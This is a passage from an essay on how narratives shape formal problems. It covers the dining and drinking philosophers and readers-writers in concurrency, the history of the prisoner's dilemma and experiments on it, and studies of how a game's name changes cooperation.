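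Chandy and Misra's method begins with dining. Each pair of neighbours shares a fork, which is either clean or dirty, and eating makes a philosopher's forks dirty. When a hungry neighbour asks for a dirty fork, its holder finishes his meal if he is eating, then cleans the fork and hands it over. A hungry philosopher keeps a clean fork until he has eaten. A philosopher who has just eaten therefore ranks behind all his neighbours. Chandy and Misra hand out the forks at the start so that these rankings don't run in a circle, and a meal can't create a circle, since the person who has eaten ranks ahead of nobody. The philosophers all follow the same rules, but their unequal starting positions break the symmetry between them, as coin flips do in Lehmann and Rabin's solution. When two thirsty philosophers want the same bottle, the method uses the forks to settle who gets it.

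Each bottle is still shared by only two philosophers. To represent a printer that four programs share, a designer has to make all four neighbours and put a bottle on each of the six lines between them. Dijkstra's method of allowances can handle a rule such as "at most three people may eat at once", which no set of lines between pairs can express.

Researchers in distributed computing took up the drinking philosophers, and Jennifer Welch and Nancy Lynch published a modular algorithm for the problem in 1993, but teachers have mostly kept to the dining version. Indiana University's *Dining Philosophers* replaces the forks with chopsticks but keeps the spaghetti, the circular table and the five chairs. Rosetta Code's *Dining philosophers*, which invites readers to solve the problem in any programming language, names the five diners Aristotle, Kant, Spinoza, Marx and Russell, and also seats them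 at a round table. These are only two examples, but both change details of the story and keep its restrictions. Even Chandy and Misra's paper may now be better known for its solution to the dining problem, which uses clean and dirty forks, than for the drinking philosophers.

### Readers and writers

In the readers and writers problem, only a process that changes the data needs exclusive access to it. Lamport preferred this problem to the dining philosophers because he thought it illustrated the same principles and mattered much more in practice.

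Lamport is partly right about the principles. Dijkstra's general version puts the philosophers on a graph, and it becomes the readers and writers problem if lines join each writer to everybody else and no line joins two readers. The general problem therefore includes both the round table and readers and writers.

A philosopher can starve in the same way as a writer in the readers-writers problem. Philosophers 2 and 4 can eat at the same time, but neither can eat at the same time as philosopher 3, who sits between them. If each always starts a new meal before the other has finished, philosopher 3 never gets to eat, just as a stream of overlapping readers keeps out a writer.

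Deadlock doesn't arise in the readers-writers problem. With a single set of data, a process waits for one thing and holds nothing while it waits, so no circle of waiting processes can form. Someone who had studied only that problem would never have met the deadlock in which every philosopher picks up the left fork and waits for the right one.

| | Dining philosophers | Readers and writers |
|---|---|---|
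| Who can't work together | Neighbours | A writer and anyone else |
| Deadlock from a circle of waiting | Yes | No, with one set of data |
| Starvation | Two neighbours can starve the person between them | Readers can starve a writer, or writers can starve readers |
| Whom to favour | The story gives no reason to prefer anyone | The main decision |
| Number of competitors | Five | Any number |

The readers and writers problem involves a choice about whom to favour, which the dining philosophers problem does not. P. J. Courtois, F. Heymans and David Parnas introduced it in 1971 in two versions. One admits new readers whenever no writer is at work, which can starve the writers. The other holds new readers back as soon as a writer is waiting, which can starve the readers. The better choice depends on how the data are used, for instance on whether reading out-of-date data does any harm.

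Lamport's claim about practice is easier to accept. Java's standard library and POSIX threads, a common programming interface on Unix-like systems, both provide read-write locks, and database systems distinguish shared locks for reading from exclusive locks for writing. These libraries have no lock for five programs in a ring, but the circular wait that the philosophers illustrate is common too. Suppose one program transfers money from account A to account B while another transfers money from B to A, and each locks the paying account first. Each then waits for the account that the other has locked, like two philosophers who share two forks and have each picked up one. A common fix is to lock accounts in order of their numbers, which is the rule about numbered forks.

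Textbooks cover the readers and writers problem, but some include the dining philosophers with little enthusiasm. A course text from Educative, an online teaching company, says the philosophers problem is famous because it is fun, rates its practical use as low, and adds that "its fame forces its inclusion here". It also warns students that an interviewer may ask about it. This is good evidence for Lamport's view that the problem is included because of its story, not its usefulness, at least in that text.

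Hoare used the readers and writers problem as an example in his paper *Monitors*, which develops a way for programs to share resources safely. He used the dining philosophers in a later paper on programs that communicate by input and output, according to a review from Queen's University in Canada.

Lamport gives no count to support his guess about theory papers, but one later case suggests that the story had a strong influence. In 1998 Yuh-Jzer Joung posed a problem he called "Congenial Talking Philosophers", in which members of one group may use a resource together but members of different groups may not. The readers and writers problem is a special case, with all the readers in one group and each writer in a group alone.

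### The value of a shared table

A problem that everybody poses in the same way is useful for comparing methods. Krzysztof Apt's obituary, *Edsger Wybe Dijkstra (1930–2002)*, calls the dining philosophers a classic benchmark for explaining new synchronization primitives, the basic operations by which programs wait for one another. Numbering the forks requires one order for all of them, Lehmann and Rabin's coin-flipping method requires random choices, and Chandy and Misra's clean-fork method requires a carefully arranged start. These methods are easy to compare because they all solve the same problem. If each group of researchers had chosen its own arrangement of printers and files, readers would first have had to work out how the arrangements differed.

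The exercise also raises many issues in a few sentences. St. Olaf College's *Solutions to the Dining Philosopher problem* asks students to avoid deadlock and starvation, treat the philosophers fairly, let several eat at once, and consider whether their solution would still work for a very large number of processors. The last question covers some of what a table of five leaves out. Loyola Marymount University's *Dining Philosophers* cites two textbook writers, Burns and Wellings, who find eight aspects of communication and coordination in the problem. The readers and writers problem would be a poor substitute in such a course because it has no circular wait for students to break.

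The story probably also gave computer scientists the word "starvation", as Lamport hints. They now use it for any process that waits forever while others proceed. They cared about the problem before the story existed, though. Dijkstra's 1965 algorithm for mutual exclusion allowed a process to wait forever, and eight months later Donald Knuth published one that didn't. This was several years before Dijkstra presented the philosophers in Belfast.

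## The prisoners: how a story adds assumptions

Unlike the story of the philosophers, which narrowed a general problem to a single round table, the story of the prisoners added people, motives and circumstances to a game that had none. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried the game on two colleagues at RAND before Albert Tucker wrote the story, so a reader can compare the two to see what Tucker added.

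### A hundred rounds for pennies

In January 1950, Flood and Dresher had the same two people play the game below 100 times. The players told each other only their choices (Roth, *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, 1993). Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's, in pennies.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| **Row plays 2** | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

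Row does better by playing 2 whatever Column does, since 0 beats −1 and 1 beats ½. Column always does better by playing 1. If both play this way, Row earns nothing and Column earns half a penny, but if Row plays 1 and Column plays 2, Row earns half a penny and Column earns a penny. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means playing 1 for Row and 2 for Column.

If both players had always defected, Row would have ended with nothing and Column with 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, they would have ended with 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents.

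These totals also show that Row took advantage of Column more often than Column did of Row. When the players both cooperated or both defected, Column earned half a penny more than Row, so 100 such rounds would have put Column 50 cents ahead. Column finished only 25 cents ahead. Compared with such a round, each round in which only one player defected moved the gap 2½ cents in that player's favour, so Row must have defected alone in ten more rounds than Column did.

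The economist Armen Alchian played against a mathematician. According to an anecdote by Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), the mathematician was apparently the first to try cooperating, Alchian was slow to respond, and the cooperation broke down just before the end. The totals fit this account if Alchian was Row.

Flood and Dresher chose a game in which equilibrium play pays badly because they wanted a hard test of the theory that people play Nash equilibria. They concluded that the theory had failed and that splitting the difference explained the results better. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) suggested adding this principle to game theory to determine the exact payments in a two-person bargain.

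Flood also printed a reply from John Nash, who had read a draft. Nash objected that the players had played one long game, in which each could react to the other's earlier moves, rather than 100 separate games. He agreed that the only exact equilibrium of the long game is to defect every time. In the last round, neither player has later rounds to consider, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But Nash thought that nobody could reason properly through 100 rounds.

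Nash suggested another plan, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round. In Flood and Dresher's game this is very nearly an equilibrium. Against an opponent who follows the plan, Row can gain at most half a penny by departing from it and Column at most a penny, both by defecting in the last round. Nash expected people to play roughly like this, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". He was struck by how little the two players had earned, and commented, "One would have thought them more rational."

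Nash also proposed a better test, in which players would keep changing opponents and learn nothing about the others' choices until the end. Flood answered that he and Dresher were glad to include the comments but would not change their interpretation. Nash's argument was stronger, because cooperation with the same partner over 100 rounds is poor evidence of what people would do in a single round.

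### Tucker's handout and the name

Tucker gave his talk to the Stanford psychologists in 1950, with a handout dated May and titled "A Two-Person Dilemma". The economist Eric Rasmusen tracked down the handout in the 1980s because other writers' citations for the game had confused him. Rasmusen (2005) recalls that Lloyd Shapley sent him to Tucker, who wrote back about the handout and an article by Philip Straffin that tells the story.

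Straffin's article "The Prisoner's Dilemma" came out in 1980. In 1983 Tucker and Straffin published a version of the handout as "A Two-Person Dilemma: The Prisoner's Dilemma". Anyone who read that version would naturally think that Tucker had named the game in 1950, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the mistake may have started there. The encyclopedia's Winter 2024 edition still credited Tucker with the name. Its October 2025 revision withdrew the credit, relying on work by F. E. Guerra-Pujol and Martinez-Garcia.

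The full name may be older than its first known appearance in print, in Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book. Tucker had already used the word "dilemma" on his handout, and he or anyone who had heard his talk could have used the full phrase aloud in the seven years before the book. Luce and Raiffa may have taken it from conversation.

Tucker may not have had Flood and Dresher's game in mind. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests that Tucker was discussing the work of his doctoral student Nash. The second of six examples in Nash's 1950 dissertation is a game with the same structure, and Nash places no particular emphasis on it.

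### What came in with the prisoners

Tucker's story and its many retellings differ from the game at RAND in several ways.

| | Game at RAND | Prisoners' story |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 100 | One |
| Stakes | Pennies | Prison sentences |
| Options | 1 and 2 | Stay silent or confess |
| Payoffs | Different for the two players | The same for both |
| Who sets the payoffs | Experimenters | A prosecutor or the police |
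| When players learn each other's choices | After every round | When it is too late to matter |

The prisoners are usually guilty. The payoff matrix does not require this, but guilt makes confessing easier to accept for readers who feel that robbers should not get off lightly. If the prisoners were innocent, confessing would be a lie that sent another innocent person to prison, and far fewer readers would accept it easily, even if the payoffs were the same.

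The prisoners' guilt also makes "cooperate" an awkward label, because a prisoner who cooperates helps an accomplice escape punishment. Two companies that agree to keep their prices high also cooperate, at their customers' expense. So do two countries that both refrain from building more weapons, but in that case most outsiders benefit. The matrix gives payoffs only for the two players, so it can't show whether their cooperation is good for anybody else. The word "cooperate" tends to make readers assume that it is, though those who think of the robbers may assume the opposite.

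The story also adds a prosecutor, who designed the payoffs to make the prisoners confess, whereas nobody needs to have designed the payoffs of an arms race. The argument for confessing depends on the prisoners knowing what the prosecutor will do in each case. Tanya and Cinque's prosecutor tells them all four possible results.

Conversable Economist's *The Prisoner's Dilemma Celebrating Its 70th Anniversary* (2020) reprints a passage from its author's textbook in which the police tell the prisoners less. An officer tells Prisoner A that his partner is confessing and will get one year, and that A will get eight years if he stays silent and five if he confesses too. Another officer tells Prisoner B the same thing, and neither mentions what will happen if both stay silent.

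A prisoner who believes the officers' speech considers only the column of the matrix in which his partner confesses, so he confesses to protect himself from a partner who has already betrayed him. In the prisoner's dilemma, confessing also gives him a shorter sentence when his partner stays silent, and this is the temptation to defect. A student who learned the game from the speech alone might conclude that people defect only because they expect others to.

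The encyclopedia's story specifies that each robber cares much more about personal freedom than about the other's welfare. Without some such assumption, the prison terms alone would not determine the payoffs. Suppose Prisoner A believes the officer and expects his partner to confess. If he confesses too, they get five years each, and if he stays silent, he gets eight and his partner gets one. If he minds his partner's years three-quarters as much as his own, the two results are equally bad for him. If he cares any more than that, he will stay silent, so he is playing a different game from a selfish prisoner who faces the same sentences.

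The matrix does not require selfish players, because payoffs can stand for anything that people care about. *The Parable of the Prisoners* (Guerra-Pujol, 2013) contrasts the usual story with an "Altruist's Dilemma", based on a suggestion by the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose Bill and Rose each already have the cap they like best, which they value at 2, and value the other's cap at 1, but each cares only about how well off the other is. Bill makes Rose better off by 1 if he gives her his cap, whether or not she gives him hers, so he gives it, and Rose does the same. Each now has a cap worth 1, but each would have preferred the other to keep a cap worth 2. Their payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the first story about the caps, except that here giving is the dominant option.

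Tanya and Cinque sit in separate isolation cells, but the matrix requires only that each player choose without knowing the other's choice. If the robbers could first talk and promise each other to stay silent, each would still do better by confessing, because the promise would not change the sentences. They lack a way to make a promise binding. The cells may lead a reader to think that the robbers' trouble is simply that they can't talk, or that people in such a dilemma can't change it.

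The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, objected to the idea that people in a dilemma are stuck in it. In a passage in Naked Capitalism's *Elinor Ostrom on the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), she notes that investigators keep prisoners apart on purpose, and that people who share a resource "are not so limited". She thought that analysts had treated the question of whether people can change their situation as a matter of logic, when they needed to find out in each case.

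Tanya and Cinque must also decide once, by the next morning. The matrix gives the payoffs of one round but not the number of rounds, which matters a great deal. Nash mentioned games in which nobody knows when the last round will be. Suppose that each round of the RAND game has the same chance of being followed by another, and that both players cooperate until the other defects. If Column defects first, Column gains a penny at once and then loses half a penny in every later round. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if Column can expect at least two more rounds, which is the case when the chance of another round is at least two in three. Row gains only half a penny by defecting first, so defecting doesn't pay if Row can expect at least one more round.

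Someone who knows only the prisoners' story may apply its argument to neighbours or trading partners who will deal with each other for years. Real accomplices might also meet again, or have friends who punish informers. The argument works only if the story rules out these possibilities, but readers who know something about crime may assume them anyway.

The story also makes the two players equal, but Flood and Dresher's players were not. In the early 1950s Nash and three colleagues, Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and Evar Nering, ran experiments with other games and noticed that players in symmetric situations often agreed on equal shares. They advised experimenters to use asymmetric games, so that there would be no obviously fair arrangement. Mutual silence is obviously fair to two prisoners who face the same sentences, but at RAND mutual cooperation paid Column twice as much as Row. Row may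 have thought it fair to defect alone now and then to reduce the difference, though we can't tell from the totals whether this was the reason for the ten extra defections.

### Real prisoners

The story has also led to research that nobody would have thought of from the matrix alone. Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange, economists at the University of Hamburg, were already planning to study altruism among prison inmates when they realized that nobody seemed to have tried the prisoner's dilemma on prisoners. *Economists finally test prisoner's dilemma on prisoners* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) quotes Lange's recollection of what he thought: "Let's use this cute title to do some serious research."

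Khadjavi and Lange (2013), in *Prisoners and their dilemma*, compared female inmates with female students. Ninety inmates of the women's prison at Vechta, in northern Germany, took part in five sessions on 14 June 2012, and 92 students played in an ordinary university laboratory (design description quoted in Improbable Research, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, with real prisoners*, 2013).

The inmates' game involved no crime or confession. Each player chose A or B. If both chose A, they earned seven points each, and if both chose B, three each. If they chose differently, the one who chose B earned nine and the other earned one. Choosing B always earned a player two more points than choosing A and reduced the partner's score by six. Khadjavi and Lange paid the inmates in coffee and cigarettes and the students in cash, according to *Study*, a report on the experiment in the magazine *Reason*.

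Each group played two versions. In one, each partner chose without knowing the other's choice. In the other, one partner chose first and the second saw that choice before deciding.

| Share who chose A (cooperated) | Inmates | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's choice | 55% | 37% |
| Choosing first | Slightly below 55% | 63% |
| Choosing second, after A | About 60% | About 60% |
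| Choosing second, after B | One person | Nobody |

Several news outlets reported that prisoners cooperate more than students. But in WBAA's *The 'Prisoner's Dilemma' Tests Women In And Out Of Jail* (2013), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo points out that the main differences between the groups were significant only at the .10 level. Chance alone would reach that level about one time in ten. When she averaged the choices people made without knowing their partner's choice, including those of players who chose first, she found no difference between inmates and students.

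Even a reliable difference between inmates and students would be hard to connect with the story. The experiment had no prosecutor or accomplice, and Khadjavi and Lange warned that inmates were more likely than students to run into other participants afterwards. If that made them cooperate, they did so partly because their situation differed from the story, in which the players meet only once. Lange guessed that people survive better in prison if they cooperate, though he also mentioned age and education as possible explanations.

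The results for players who chose second are more useful because the two groups behaved alike. About 60% of second players rewarded a partner who had chosen A, though choosing B would have earned them two more points. A first player could therefore expect about 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6 points from choosing A and about 3 from choosing B. Even someone who cares only about points can do better by cooperating when their partner will see the choice. The students' choices as first players fit this reasoning, but the inmates' choices barely changed. Lange suggested that students could predict their partners better because they were alike, while inmates were unsure of one another and afraid of being exploited.

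### Whether the story belongs to the model

Mary Morgan, a historian of economics, came to reject the view that the prisoners are a teaching aid and the matrix is the real model. *The curious case of the prisoner's dilemma* (Morgan, 2007) begins with her doubt about the stories that economists tell with the game. They seemed to her "curiously unsatisfactory" because once someone calls a situation a prisoner's dilemma, everybody knows that the players will defect.

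Morgan then points out that the matrix is only a table of numbers. The accompanying text states the rules, for example that the players choose at the same moment and can't collaborate. She argues that the text also brings in economists' unstated assumptions that each player is individually rational and that a good theory has to end in an equilibrium. Economists need all of this before they can use the game to reason about a real case. Morgan (2012), in *Model Situations, Typical Cases, and Exemplary Narratives*, later described the prisoners as "thin model men", descendants of the rational economic man of older theory.

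Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer agree that the story is a necessary part of the model but think that Morgan has put the assumptions about rationality in the wrong place. They separate the matrix and the story from what they call the "theory proper", meaning the general definitions and theorems of game theory. The theory proper includes several *solution concepts*, which are methods for working out what the players in a game will or should do. One method discards every option that is worse than another whatever the other players do, and another looks for a Nash equilibrium. Each rests on different assumptions about what the players know and how well they reason, and these assumptions are part of the theory. The story gives a reason for choosing one method over another in a particular situation.

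An economist would write the same matrix for both versions of the prisoners' story. But the method of discarding worse options requires each player to know the results of all their own options. Tanya and Cinque know these results because the prosecutor has told them. The prisoners in the textbook have heard only part of the matrix, so the method doesn't apply to them.

Their best example, the chain store paradox, is a game that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has branches in several towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If one opens, the store can either start a price war or share the market, and a price war costs it more.

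One method for such games, *backward induction*, starts from the last move. In the last town the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the competitor, expecting this, opens a shop. In the second-to-last town, a price war would not change what happens in the last, so the store shares there too. By the same argument, the store shares in every town, and every competitor opens a shop.

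Selten accepted the logic but found the advice unconvincing. A store that started price wars against the first few competitors would get a reputation for toughness, and the rest would probably stay away. He wrote that he would follow this deterrence theory himself, and that he had met nobody who said they would follow the induction. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer conclude that this judgement rests on what people know about shops and competitors, which the formal structure leaves out.

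The same difficulty had come up nearly thirty years earlier in the RAND game. By backward induction, both players should defect in all 100 rounds, but Nash expected them to cooperate for most of the game because they were people with a limited ability to reason.

The prisoner's dilemma gives Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer much weaker support. When the prisoners meet once and know their sentences, discarding worse options and looking for a Nash equilibrium both lead to confession, so the story isn't needed to choose between the two methods. A theorist could also reply that Selten's intuition shows only that his game left something out, and add the competitors' uncertainty about the store to the rules. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer themselves note that game theory has grown to cover reputation and incomplete information. But the theorist would still need some account of shops and competitors to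 know what to add.

Morgan is right that a matrix alone doesn't tell anybody how to play, but the rules she finds in the text don't need the prisoners. "Each player chooses once, without knowing the other's choice" states them completely, and it is part of the formal structure even if nobody prints it beside the matrix. The story is harder to replace when an economist has to decide whether a real situation resembles the game. Quack and Herfeld, in *The Role of Narratives in Transferring Rational Choice Models into Political Science*, find this in the work of William Riker, who brought game theory into political science in the 1960s. The theory's founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, had wanted their terms to be free of "any meaning which the verbal associations of names may suggest". Riker had to add narratives again to match their abstract games with actual political coalitions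 and to test whether they fit.

An added assumption may also point researchers towards something useful. Johnson and Salahshour (2026), in *Seventy-five years later, the prisoner's dilemma narrative continues to impart new wisdom*, retell the story's history for physicists, whose methods have revived the study of the game over the past two decades. They argue that the original narrative contained hints of a solution to the problem of cooperation it was meant to describe, and that these hints foreshadowed a line of current research. Any such hints must lie in the details Tucker added, because defecting is dominant in the matrix.

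People who know what later researchers discovered can find a forerunner of it in almost any detail of the story. The separate cells might foreshadow work on communication, and the prosecutor might foreshadow work on outsiders who change the payoffs. To show that the story helped, a historian would need to find a researcher who got the idea from it. Repeated play with the same partner, one of the main routes to cooperation, doesn't seem to have come from the story, since the prisoners choose only once. Nash described it in his comments on the game that Flood and Dresher's colleagues had played for pennies.

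## How the name of a game changes the way people play it

The prisoners' story added guilt, police and separate cells to a game that two colleagues had played for pennies at RAND. An experimenter can instead add only a name of two or three words and see whether people play differently. If the experimenter keeps the payoffs and rules the same for everyone and assigns the names at random, a reliable difference in play must come from the name.

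*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) mentions a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma said to represent "international negotiations" than in one said to represent "economic bargaining".

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

The best-known experiment of this kind appears in "The Name of the Game", a 2004 paper by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross. Pairs of Stanford students played a prisoner's dilemma for seven rounds. The experimenters called it the "Community Game" for some pairs and the "Wall Street Game" for others, and changed nothing else in the instructions.

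Bernold and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, list the experiment as having 48 players and a 34.6 percentage point gap in cooperation between the two names. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* reports that the students were more than twice as likely to cooperate under the Community name. Both figures can be right only if less than 35% of players cooperated under the Wall Street name, which fits the usual summary that about one-third cooperated under that name and two-thirds under the Community name.

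Liberman and her colleagues also tested whether people who knew the players could predict their choices. In the first experiment, dormitory advisers picked out the students they thought most likely to cooperate or to defect. In the second, instructors made predictions about Israeli pilots they had taught. Neither group's predictions separated the cooperators from the defectors, and both groups expected the game's name to matter far less than it did.

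The Stanford sample had only 24 pairs. Partners stayed together for all seven rounds, so one early defection could spoil the rest of a pair's game and widen the overall gap. But the name already affected choices in the first round, before anyone had seen a partner's move. The experiment had no version without a name, so it can't show whether "Community" raised cooperation, "Wall Street" lowered it, or both.

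### Wanting to cooperate and expecting it

A name could change what people want, so that players of a Community Game enjoy cooperating more or feel worse about defecting. It could also change what they expect the other player to do without changing what they want.

Expectations can matter in a prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting is dominant, because many people, like most of Khadjavi and Lange's second players, won't take advantage of someone who has cooperated. Suppose that in the trade of caps, Bill's guilt about keeping his cap when Rose gives hers cancels 2 of the 3 he would gain.

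| What the result is worth to Bill | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2 | 0 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

If Bill thinks Rose will give with probability *p*, giving is worth 2*p* to him on average and keeping is worth 1. He should give if *p* is more than one half. A name that raises his estimate of *p* from 40% to 60% raises the value of giving from 0.8 to 1.2, so he switches from keeping to giving, though his feelings about caps and Rose haven't changed.

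If Rose feels the same way, the game has two Nash equilibria, one where both players give and one where both keep, as in Rousseau's stag hunt. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, show how a name could affect which equilibrium players reach in such a game. Two players each earn 9 if both choose *a* and 7 if both choose *b*. If they choose differently, the one who chose *a* gets nothing and the other gets 8. If the experimenter calls this "the let's get 9 game", each player has a reason to expect the other to choose *a*. If the experimenter calls it "the let's get 7 game", each may expect the other to choose *b*.

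Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. People cooperated more when the prisoner's dilemma was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Stock Market Game". Bernold and colleagues report a gap of 18.5 points in a single round, with 448 players. The effect of the name disappeared under each of two changes that Ellingsen and colleagues made to the game.

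In one version, only one of the two players, Bill, chose his own move. Since Rose couldn't choose, Bill had no reason to think that her move depended on the name of the game. But the name was still in his instructions, and his choice still affected how much Rose earned. If the name "Community" had made people want to cooperate, it should still have done so in this version.

In the other version, one player moved first and the second saw the move before choosing. The second player has nothing to guess, so the name can't affect her if it works only by changing what players expect of each other. The first player still has to predict her reply. If Rose has the feelings in the table, she will give if Bill gives and keep if he keeps. Bill ends with 2 by giving and 1 by keeping, so he gives whatever the game is called. He doesn't need a hint about which equilibrium Rose has in mind because his move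 determines which one they reach.

A first player who is unsure about Rose's feelings might still use the game's name to guess whether she would return a favour, so expectations could have produced an effect here too. They didn't, which supports Ellingsen and colleagues' specific conclusion that names are "coordination devices". But the evidence is partly the absence of effects, and a small effect on what people want could have gone unnoticed.

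Other experimenters asked players directly what they expected others to do. Eriksson and Strimling found that players with the same expectations contributed similar amounts to a common pot, whichever name they had heard for the game. This is weaker evidence, because someone who has already decided to contribute little may justify it by saying that most people would do the same. Ellingsen and colleagues avoided this problem by changing what a player needed to guess.

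### Not letting others down

Dufwenberg and colleagues suggest that a name may also affect play by changing what a player thinks others expect of him. He may feel guilty if he gives them less.

In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money, say $1000, and the other has to accept. An experimenter could call it "the let's split a grand game" for some dictators and "the German tipping game" for others. A dictator who wants to avoid guilt may give half in the first case and small change in the second, because he thinks that is what the recipient expects. The recipient makes no choice, so the name can't have changed the dictator's prediction of what the recipient will do.

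They work out the same idea for a *public goods game*, a version of the prisoner's dilemma for several players. Each of three players has 20 units of money and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among them. A player gets back half a unit for every unit he puts in, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing. Suppose a player also feels guilt worth γ (gamma) for every unit by which he falls short of what he believes the others expect. Each unit he contributes up to that amount costs him ½ and reduces his guilt by γ, so if γ is greater than ½, he contributes exactly what he thinks they expect. With γ = 1 and an expected contribution of 12, he loses 6 by contributing 12 and suffers guilt worth 12 by contributing nothing. If a different name for the game led him to think that the others expected only 6, he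 would contribute 6.

Dufwenberg and colleagues found in an experiment that descriptions of the game changed both what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them. Their results are consistent with guilt, but equally consistent with a wish to return kindness. Ellingsen's experiment is some evidence against guilt, because players did not respond to the name when their partner couldn't choose. Such a partner can still have hopes, so a player who feared disappointing her should still have responded.

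### The words on the options

The dictator game is a useful test because the dictator doesn't have to predict anyone else's move. In *Do People Care about Social Context?*, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) used it to find out whether names and labels matter when only one person decides. Dictators did not respond to them, according to a short review of these experiments in *Investigating Dishonesty*. The review also mentions a later experiment in which describing the decision in terms of taxes did affect American dictators, after the experimenters had made the dictators' political identity prominent.

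The words used to label the options seem to affect choices more than the name of the game does. Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, found that morally loaded words changed choices in a version of the dictator game. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Valerio Capraro and David Rand in which people chose between an equal division of money and a more efficient one, which produced more in total. People leaned towards the equal option when it was labelled "more fair" and the efficient one "less fair", but towards the efficient option when it was labelled "more generous" and the equal one "less generous".

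Expectations don't easily explain these results. The difference may arise because players learn little about the particular acts in a game from its name. Someone playing a "community" game can keep the money and still think well of himself, but this is harder if the instructions label that choice "less fair". *The power of moral words* also cites Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, who traced such effects to people's sense of what is socially appropriate.

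### "Cooperate" and other neutral words

Most experimenters who study the prisoner's dilemma remove any wording that might influence the players. They give the options names like A and B, as Khadjavi and Lange did for the inmates they studied, and then describe the results in words the players never saw, such as "cooperate" and "defect".

In *Speaking the Same Language*, Zhong, Loewenstein and Murnighan (2007) gave some participants the researchers' own labels for the game, the choices and the outcomes, and gave others no labels. People who saw the labels cooperated significantly more. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports a related experiment in which some players chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat" and others between A and B. The players could also pay to punish their partners. Those who saw the moral labels punished defectors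 more often, and cooperated more when they faced punishment themselves. "I cheat" is much harsher than "I defect", so this experiment shows less about the standard vocabulary than Zhong and colleagues' does.

Suppose an experimenter reports that 40% of players cooperated. If the players chose between A and B, 40% is the share who chose A, and it would probably have been higher if they had known that A meant cooperating. Neither figure is the true rate of cooperation, because they measure slightly different things. A reader who sees only the word "cooperated" can't tell which one the experimenter measured.

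Players can supply their own label when a game has none. Eriksson and Strimling described a public goods game to Americans recruited online, without naming it. Each of four people would receive 100 units and decide how many to put in a pot, which the experimenters would double and share out. Afterwards, 61% of the 193 participants said the game clearly reminded them of teamwork. Those participants had said they would put in 55.9 units on average, and the others 44.7.

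Eriksson and Strimling then gave the same description to 90 more people but called the game "The Teamwork Game" or "The Paying Taxes Game". Contributions averaged 56.9 under the first name and 40.7 under the second. The name "Teamwork" therefore produced about the same contributions as thinking of teamwork unprompted. The decisions in both studies were hypothetical, and people in the first study might have decided to be generous and then concluded that the game resembled teamwork. A third study addressed both weaknesses by paying some participants and asking some about teamwork before they decided.

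Orma villagers in Kenya recognized the public goods game as a *harambee*, a local institution for contributing to a common cause. They may have played it by the rules of the harambee rather than as an abstract problem about units and multipliers.

Experimenters can't be sure that a game's name will replace the associations players bring to it. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked a representative sample of Americans to say in their own words what the dictator game reminded them of in everyday life. Their answers ranged from giving to charity to investing in the stock market. Two people chosen at random had an 84% chance of giving answers from different broad categories. Detemple called the game a "decision situation" for some participants and a "community decision situation" for others, but the extra word did not systematically change what they thought of.

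### Failures and reversals

The Community name doesn't always raise contributions. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that in a repeated game where some players contributed first and others followed, people contributed significantly more when the experimenters called it the Wall Street game than when they called it the Community game. The effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them, so here too the name apparently affected contributions by changing players' beliefs.

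Dufwenberg and colleagues found in an experiment that giving a game a community name instead of a neutral one raised contributions in Switzerland and lowered them in Germany. They suggested that the German word *Gemeinschaft* has unpleasant historical associations in Germany but pleasant ones in Switzerland.

Bernold and colleagues tested four names for a game on 188 people in Zurich: "Community Game", "Wall Street Game", "Environment Game" and "Game". In groups of four, each player had 20 points, and each point put into the pot returned 0.4 points to every member of the group. When people played once, the average contribution was 11.2 points under the Community name, 11.5 under Wall Street and 10.5 under the plain name, and the differences were not significant.

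Each player also stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. Players don't need to guess what the others will contribute when they answer this, so a name that affects only expectations should make no difference to their answers. The names mostly made no difference, though the Wall Street players offered more than the Community players (*p* = 0.041). Four names make six pairs to compare, so even if the names had no effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one pair would differ at the 5% level.

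The same people then played ten rounds, with new partners each time. Contributions began at similar levels under both names, but under Wall Street they fell from 10.5 points to 4.6. Over all ten rounds the average was 11.2 under Community and 7.4 under Wall Street. Bernold and colleagues found that the difference came mainly from players who had earlier shown concern for others' earnings, and who kept contributing in the Community sessions. The researchers suggest that the name may have encouraged these people to act on values they already had.

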